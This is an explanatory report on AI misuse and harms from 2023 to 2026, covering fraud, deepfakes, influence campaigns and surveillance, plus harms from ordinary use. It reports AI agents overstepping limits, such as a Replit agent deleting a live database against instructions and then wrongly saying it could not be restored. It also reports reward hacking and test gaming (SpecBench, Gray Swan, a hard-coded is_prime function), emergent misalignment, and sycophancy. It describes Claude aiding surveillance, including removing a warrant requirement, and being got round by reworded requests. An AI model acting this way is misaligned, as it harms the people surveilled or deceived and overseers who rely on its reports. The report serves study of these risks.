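1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
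2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that most had skipped some of the steps. A study might show that a model can write a convincing phishing email without considering that mail filters and browser warnings can still protect the victim. They concluded that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

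When they tried the method themselves, they judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable and saw few good defenses. So the framework doesn't always favor openness, even when applied by people who clearly see a lot of value in open models.

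I would put more weight on the method than on the verdict about software flaws, which is from early 2024.

AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. An assessment of today's open models would have to start again from the first step.

The marginal risk of open weights also depends on how well closed models are guarded. If a determined person can talk a closed model into helping, an open model of similar ability adds mainly privacy and a lower price. As companies get better at catching misuse, open models become more attractive to the people those companies have shut out, so the marginal risk can rise even if the open models stay the same.

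### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model to score as high on the same tests. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The best open models were about three months behind on this measure.

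The lag looks longer on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, however, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*) and four months in May 2026 (Epoch AI). The measured lag also depends a good deal on the test. The figures above suggest a longer lag on hacking than on general ability, but CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall ability and only about four months behind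 on hacking.

A lag of only months can also mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the jumps of April 2026. Still, all the estimates from 2026 fall between about three and seven months. AISI treats this as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. That is a short time for an organisation that takes a year to replace old software.

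### Governments take up the matter

Governments began discussing these dangers together in 2023, when there was far less evidence. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on July 18 that year, with Britain in the chair. Secretary-General António Guterres told the council that generative AI had "enormous potential for good and evil at scale". He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale, and he also named malfunctioning systems as a major concern. He supported creating a UN body to help govern the technology.

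Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke. He described AI systems as open to misuse and unpredictable, and said the two problems were connected. A system that helps people understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon, and users find applications that its developers never anticipated. A system may also show subtle faults after release that were missed during development. Clark told the council that governments couldn't leave AI development to private companies alone, and asked them to create reliable ways of testing AI systems. He had a commercial interest in how governments would regulate AI, but the request was reasonable, since at the time the companies largely tested their own products.

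The council took no formal action. Russia's representative questioned whether it was the right place for the discussion at all.

At the Bletchley Park summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and acknowledged that people didn't fully understand what the models could do.

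A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. This agreement was also voluntary and depended on companies giving the testers access. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute for this work and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its testers can examine a closed model before release and ask the developer to fix the problems they find, but they can do this with an open model only until its weights are published.

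## Fraud, fake media and surveillance, 2023 to 2026

The governments at Bletchley Park named cybersecurity and biotechnology as their main concerns in November 2023. Most of the misuse in the news at the time was simpler, with people using generative AI to imitate other people. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024 and identified how people had misused the technology. The team came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and two sister organisations.

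### What people reported first

The team used a monitoring tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and searched by hand for articles pairing words such as "deepfake" with words such as "victim". A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, the team had 191 cases. They left out accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact.

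Marchal and colleagues distinguished between exploiting an AI system's normal capabilities, such as by cloning a politician's voice, and attacking the system itself, such as by corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploitation. Almost all the attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and the team found only two real ones. In one, artists tried to stop AI companies from training on their work. The other gave users a chatbot without restrictions.

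Impersonation was the most common tactic (56 instances), mostly in audio or video, followed by invented online personas (48), mass production of content (44) and fabricated evidence (34). One case could count several times. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27 percent), followed by making money from products and services (21 percent) and fraud (18 percent).

Most cases required little technical skill. People forged documents and impersonated others long before generative AI, but the technology made both cheaper and let more people do them. Some uses didn't clearly break the developers' rules. For example, consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff generated flattering news stories for her campaign website.

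Press reports are better evidence that a kind of misuse exists than of how common it is. Marchal and colleagues point out that journalists favour sensational cases and that companies may keep attacks private. A fake video of a president is usually more newsworthy than a well-written phishing email, whose recipient may never suspect that a machine wrote it. The count therefore probably overstates impersonation and understates ordinary machine-written text. The finding about skill also calls for caution, since skilled attackers are presumably better at staying out of the news.

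### The Arup video call

One of the 191 cases was a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The email was a phishing message, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, and it led to a video meeting.

The employee had doubts but joined the call anyway. China Daily (2024) reported that the doubts faded when the employee saw the finance chief and several colleagues on the screen, all of whom were fake. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that, according to police, the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public recordings. The fake participants gave instructions but couldn't hold a conversation.

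The fraudsters then ended the meeting and sent further orders by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to Dezeen, and Fortune (2024) put the loss at $25.6 million. The fraud was discovered when the employee contacted head office. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images (Computing, *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*).

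The fraudsters controlled every channel the employee relied on, so what may have felt like several confirmations all came from the same people. The email led to the meeting, and the meeting made the later messages believable. The employee accepted familiar faces and voices as proof of identity, which was reasonable when few criminals could fake a whole meeting. But senior executives often have hours of video online for anyone to copy. A call to head office on a number the company already had would probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer.

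Hong Kong police advised people to test a suspicious caller's identity by asking questions, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. That should work against a recording, but it is less effective against software that changes a voice live. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) mentions online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements, coughs and sneezes on video didn't match the audio. Calling back on a known number works against both recordings and live voice changing.

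It's hard to tell how common such frauds were in Hong Kong. A legislator's question, published with the government's written reply in *LCQ9* in June 2024, cited a study that reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in one year. The Standard reported that the security secretary told the legislature about only three cases since the previous year. In one, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans, and police arrested nine people. The study may have counted attempts that companies blocked, whereas police mostly learn of frauds that people report.

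### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's complaint centre published separate figures for AI for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 percent of all complaints. Losses in these cases were $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion total. People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39 percent of the AI-related losses.

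The table compares AI-related complaints with all complaints of the same type, using the FBI's totals. "Business email compromise" means posing as an executive or a supplier to get a payment, as in the Arup case.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
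| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Employment | $13 million | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI and makes up a large part of the AI-related total. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging. When complaints about the same type of fraud are compared, AI-related losses are higher for some types and lower for others. The figures for business email compromise are based on only 135 complaints. Arup's loss alone was almost as large as all the AI-related losses of this type that Americans reported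 in 2025.

These figures are also uncertain because the FBI depends on what victims noticed. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* says the total covers schemes "referencing AI". Someone deceived by a chatbot that passed for a person wouldn't mention AI. But a victim may wrongly guess that a scammer used AI, and a fake investment in an "AI trading" product might count even if the criminals used none. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most of those frauds used no AI.

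The Consumer Federation of America gave a higher estimate, putting AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It adjusted the FBI's figures to try to account for unreported crimes. Its estimates for AI fraud, cryptocurrency fraud and all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to have used one multiplier throughout. If so, the $6.3 billion adds no separate evidence about how often criminals use AI. The FBI did not count AI-related complaints in earlier years, so there is no official trend yet.

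Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were invented people played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep talking. The 2018 report on malicious use had predicted that AI would weaken the trade-off between the number of victims and the attention each one gets, and this case is a fairly clear example.

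The studio also paid gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, to convince suspicious customers that the app was genuine. Claude complied in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app and neither the deception nor the charges were visible from within a conversation. In a few cases Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who were seriously ill or in distress, but continued anyway. Anthropic did not say how much money users lost.

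### Sexual images of real people

A fake picture can humiliate a classmate as long as the victim is recognisable, even if everyone knows it is fake. Cost and access therefore matter more for this kind of abuse than the latest advance in image quality. Open-weight image generators have been available since 2022, and websites sell "undressing" as a service to customers who would not know how to run a generator themselves.

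Marchal and colleagues had already found this market in 2023. In their data, people made non-consensual sexual images of adults for money in 11 instances and to harass someone in 8. The victims in the harassment cases were all female and included high school students.

The largest known episode involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not examine the users' requests, so the total may include images of invented people and of adults who had agreed.

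On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in public replies. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Other companies' models could have produced similar pictures, but their developers generally tried to prevent it. On X, the tool was free at first and required no skill, and the victims' photographs and an audience were on the same platform.

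Figures on child abuse material have also risen sharply, though not all of them measure what AI produces. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it collected for training AI. The Amazon reports are therefore little evidence of how much new material people are generating.

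The FBI's complaint centre recorded only 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children in 2025. That probably undercounts the victims, since shame and fear often keep them from reporting. The centre received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, but it did not say how many of the images were AI-made.

### Elections and influence campaigns

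Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice, in an apparent attempt to keep them from voting in the primary.

Studies after the elections found much less AI misinformation than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the others, they thought people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified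 during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in that result, and fact-checkers don't see everything, but the figure is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's findings.

Neither shows that AI had no effect. Fakes can also make people doubt genuine recordings, a harm that counting deepfakes would not measure. Marchal and colleagues describe politicians and other prominent people dismissing unfavourable evidence as AI-generated, which leaves others to prove that it is real.

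By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI-made material was an ordinary part of campaigning. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The increase looks so large partly because the implied 2024 total was only about $60,000, and that count may well have missed some ads.

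Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one that showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI, so voters often had to work out for themselves what was real, though an undisclosed background image is much less deceptive than a fabricated speech.

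None of these figures shows that AI-generated ads changed votes. The $187 million paid for showing the ads, an expense campaigns have always had. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare voters who saw an AI-made ad with similar voters who saw the ad the campaign would otherwise have run. If the AI version persuaded more people, that would be much stronger evidence than the amount spent.

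Covert influence campaigns also produce a lot of content with little effect. Anthropic described nine that had used Claude. In one, a French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts on X helped promote the articles, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

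Anthropic rated each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to a single community on one platform, to six. It put the LKM network in category two and a Kenyan operator who generated political tweets in batches of 50 in category one. The highest rating it gave was four, for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily through a local radio station. In general, the campaigns with the widest reach used state media that already had an audience. Generative AI makes articles very cheap to produce, but finding readers is still difficult.

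Anthropic often sees a campaign while someone is still preparing it, and it stopped several before they could build an audience, so some might otherwise have reached more people. The scale also measures how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone or how much harm it does. In one operation, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude copy an activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were being deceived. Such a deception may be dangerous for those contacts even though it reaches very few people.

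### Surveillance

A government that wants to watch its citizens usually has more material than its staff can read, so AI's ability to process text in bulk is immediately useful. Anthropic found a Chinese intelligence unit concerned with religious affairs that had once had many teams of analysts. With an AI assistant, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and members of the Falun Gong religious movement.

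Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The cases in the report fit his description. Cheaper surveillance is still worrying because the number of people a state can watch has often depended on how many analysts it could pay.

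Claude's refusals stopped only part of this work. In another Chinese case, it refused to produce a weekly report for suppressing unrest. The user then changed the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", including by intercepting their petitions and monitoring their movements. Elsewhere, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic relied partly on its own judgement to determine who was behind these accounts.

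The most far-reaching system was built for Mali's state intelligence service. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform called Lakana 360. It covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, though probably fewer people, since many own more than one card. The platform collected call records, text messages and voice calls. It could also recognise a speaker who changed SIM cards, flag people who used encryption, and infer secret meetings.

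Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. A dossier could therefore have serious consequences for the person it describes, even if the model made mistakes in it.

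Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from developing the platform further with Claude, but it couldn't affect the local model that produced the dossiers. To prevent the system from being used, Anthropic would have had to recognise the project while the consultant was still building it.

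## Harm from ordinary use, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI also does harm when its developer and its user both mean well. In many of these cases, the developer could not measure what it wanted from the model, so it rewarded something similar that it could measure, such as a user's approval or a passed test. Training then produced a model that was good at getting the reward. Other cases start with a plausible mistake that nobody checks, or with an agent that has access to far more than its task requires.

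### Approval as a target

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

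OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the training system scores the model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

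Some invented numbers show how a change in weighting can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Once approval counts for half the score, training favors the flattering answer, even though the answers are the same in both cases and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

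OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem, partly because they had the same weakness as the training. The company tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but one of its measures was how often they gave a thumbs-up. None of the release checks tested for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block future releases even when user tests look good.

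OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Flattery may cost someone money when it concerns a business plan, but it can do much more damage when the user is angry, paranoid or thinking about suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

### The state lawsuits over ChatGPT

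On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, and that the chatbot can therefore reinforce dangerous beliefs, give harmful medical advice and encourage users to hurt themselves or others. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits.

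No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. OpenAI has acknowledged that it released an overly flattering model in April 2025 and that some of its testers had doubts. But that version was available for less than a week, and the states object to ChatGPT's design much more generally.

It will be hard to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Even if saved conversations show that it gave a suicidal person a terrible answer, they can't establish what that person would have done otherwise. ChatGPT has so many users that some will be in crisis in any given week whatever it does. The states may not need to prove causation for every claim. Their accusation that OpenAI misled consumers about safety depends heavily on what the company said and knew, while their public nuisance claim is more directly about harm to residents.

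In *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Eric Porterfield replied that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. He conceded that no system can be perfect and said OpenAI wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

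OpenAI also says that 90 percent of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity, and that half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because the lawsuits are largely about the other 10 percent, and half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation apparently continue after the reminder.

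The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT deals with young people. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A test score can go wrong as a target in much the same way as approval. Reward hacking is easiest to see in programming, where a developer often judges an agent's work by running automatic tests. Suppose a user asks for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and supplies three tests: 7 and 13 are prime, and 10 is not. This function passes all of them:

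```
def is_prime(number):
    return number in (7, 13)
```

It gives the wrong answer for every prime number, including 11. A person would notice this at once in a two-line program, but probably not in one of 50,000 lines.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating system kernel. They gave each agent a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. They then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as

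$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification should have had a gap of zero.

Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, but they often scored much lower on the hidden ones. With Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods Zhao and colleagues used for refining its programs. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also had large gaps.

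One agent's "compiler", which should have translated any code into instructions for a computer, was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. That is clearly reward hacking. But many other gaps came from features that worked separately and failed together, which can happen simply because an agent is bad at combining them. The user gets broken software in both cases, but because the measure counts both as reward hacking, a high gap alone isn't good evidence that an agent was exploiting the tests.

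*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined. The hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems, although there were only 9 of these, compared with 145 clear ones. The study found no significant trend over time. It also noted that newer models might hack less on its problems only because they can now solve them properly, and might hack on harder tasks instead.

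The newest figures differ widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave agents a chance to cheat. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four models are recent, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce the problem.

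TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan still wants cheating rates very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If each chance were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time would have about a 55 percent probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. At 4.1 percent, the probability would be about 98 percent. Agents may have fewer temptations to cheat in real work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, so these numbers only illustrate how small rates add up.

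A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave more dangerously in other settings. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model to reward hack and put it in simulations of recent incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The model took part in unauthorised cyberattacks in every simulation, while the version without that training never did. Yet ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem. The researchers tentatively called reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for the real incidents.

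### Narrow training with wide effects

Researchers had already seen bad habits spread this way in an experiment on a different question. A group led by Jan Betley at the nonprofit Truthful AI was studying how well language models can describe themselves. They had trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking, though the word "risk" appeared nowhere in the training data. The group next trained a model to write insecure code. When they asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they decided to check whether the rating was accurate.

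Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a programming request followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that in some answers the model said that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to poison him.

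The group called this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions, the retrained model's rate was 5.9 percent. Most answers were still normal, so the problem would be easy to miss in a quick check.

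Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its account of the experiment. The effect therefore seems to depend on the assistant in the examples giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

The group also tested a model trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code was much more likely than this one to give malicious answers to innocent questions, so its training had done more than remove its refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. An open model from the Chinese company Alibaba was also affected.

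Training data without code can also cause emergent misalignment. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40 percent of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports similar effects from wrong advice about subjects such as law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a company is more likely to overlook subtle errors in its training data.

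Anthropic found a related effect from reward hacking in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work. Strict instructions not to cheat made this worse. This fits the result with educational code, because rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to disobey if cheating was forbidden, but not if it was allowed.

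Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training a model on bad code or bad advice can lead it to talk of enslaving humans. In their account, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or "personas", from its pre-training text. Further training on harmful answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers, and those personas also behave badly in other ways.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened or weakened these features and kept the ten that changed the model's behaviour most. Strengthening one of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made normal GPT-4o misaligned,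 and weakening it suppressed misaligned answers in the retrained models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the feature directly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer would find it hard to remove all such text because it includes a good deal of ordinary fiction.

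Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how similar a question was to the training examples. The closer the question, the more malicious the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the effect fell by 52.5 percent on average. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its answers did not show the same relationship with distance.

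The correlation probably looks stronger than it would for single answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time. Their results are good evidence against the idea that training switches the whole model to an evil character, but weaker evidence against personas playing any part, since a character could be partly strengthened and appear mostly in familiar settings. Distance can predict which questions will draw a bad answer, but unlike personas, it doesn't offer a reason why a model trained on bad code would produce political views about human slavery.

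These experiments used deliberately bad data, which a company adapting a model for its own use normally would not do. Wang and colleagues found that flawed data written by people caused broad misalignment only in limited circumstances, such as when the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also reversed the effect with only about 200 good examples. But a company has to notice the problem before it can fix it, and one that adapts a model to write code may never ask it about anything else.

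### Confident mistakes in AI-written code

A language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with court precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. People are less likely to catch mistakes in code, because a program with a security flaw usually works until someone attacks it.

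Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 language models for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025). In 45 percent of cases, the code contained a known type of security flaw. Newer and larger models more often wrote code that worked, but their code wasn't noticeably safer. These tasks made security flaws likely, so the rate for all AI-written code should be lower. Veracode also did not give the tasks to human programmers, who make many of the same errors, so the result does not show how much risk AI adds.

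Models also invent the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download and use in their own programs. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. The share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open models. Most of the models were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

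A package name invented by a model normally causes only an error message. But almost anyone can publish a package on the main public sites, so an attacker can publish one under the invented name and wait for people to download it. The attack works only if models invent the same name repeatedly. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, 43 percent of the names came back every time.

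The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed in early 2024 that people do follow such advice. He published an empty package under a name that chatbots had invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A project from Alibaba told its users to install it. Had the package been malicious, the attacker wouldn't have needed to contact any of the victims or tamper with the models. Checking that a package exists doesn't protect anyone once someone has registered the name, so a programmer also has to check who published it.

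### Agents with too much access

An AI agent can act on its own mistake immediately, whereas a person given bad advice by a chatbot has a chance to reconsider before following it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it himself.

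Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the database an agent works on from the one customers use, and started building a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

Lemkin told his agent his rule but left it with the access to break that rule, as Summer Yue had done when she told her email agent to ask first. Better training might make agents follow such rules more often, but limiting their access works even when the model gets the rule wrong, because an agent without permission to delete can't delete anything.

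Requiring a coding agent to ask before every change slows it down, and people who receive dozens of approval requests soon stop reading them. It seems more sensible to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

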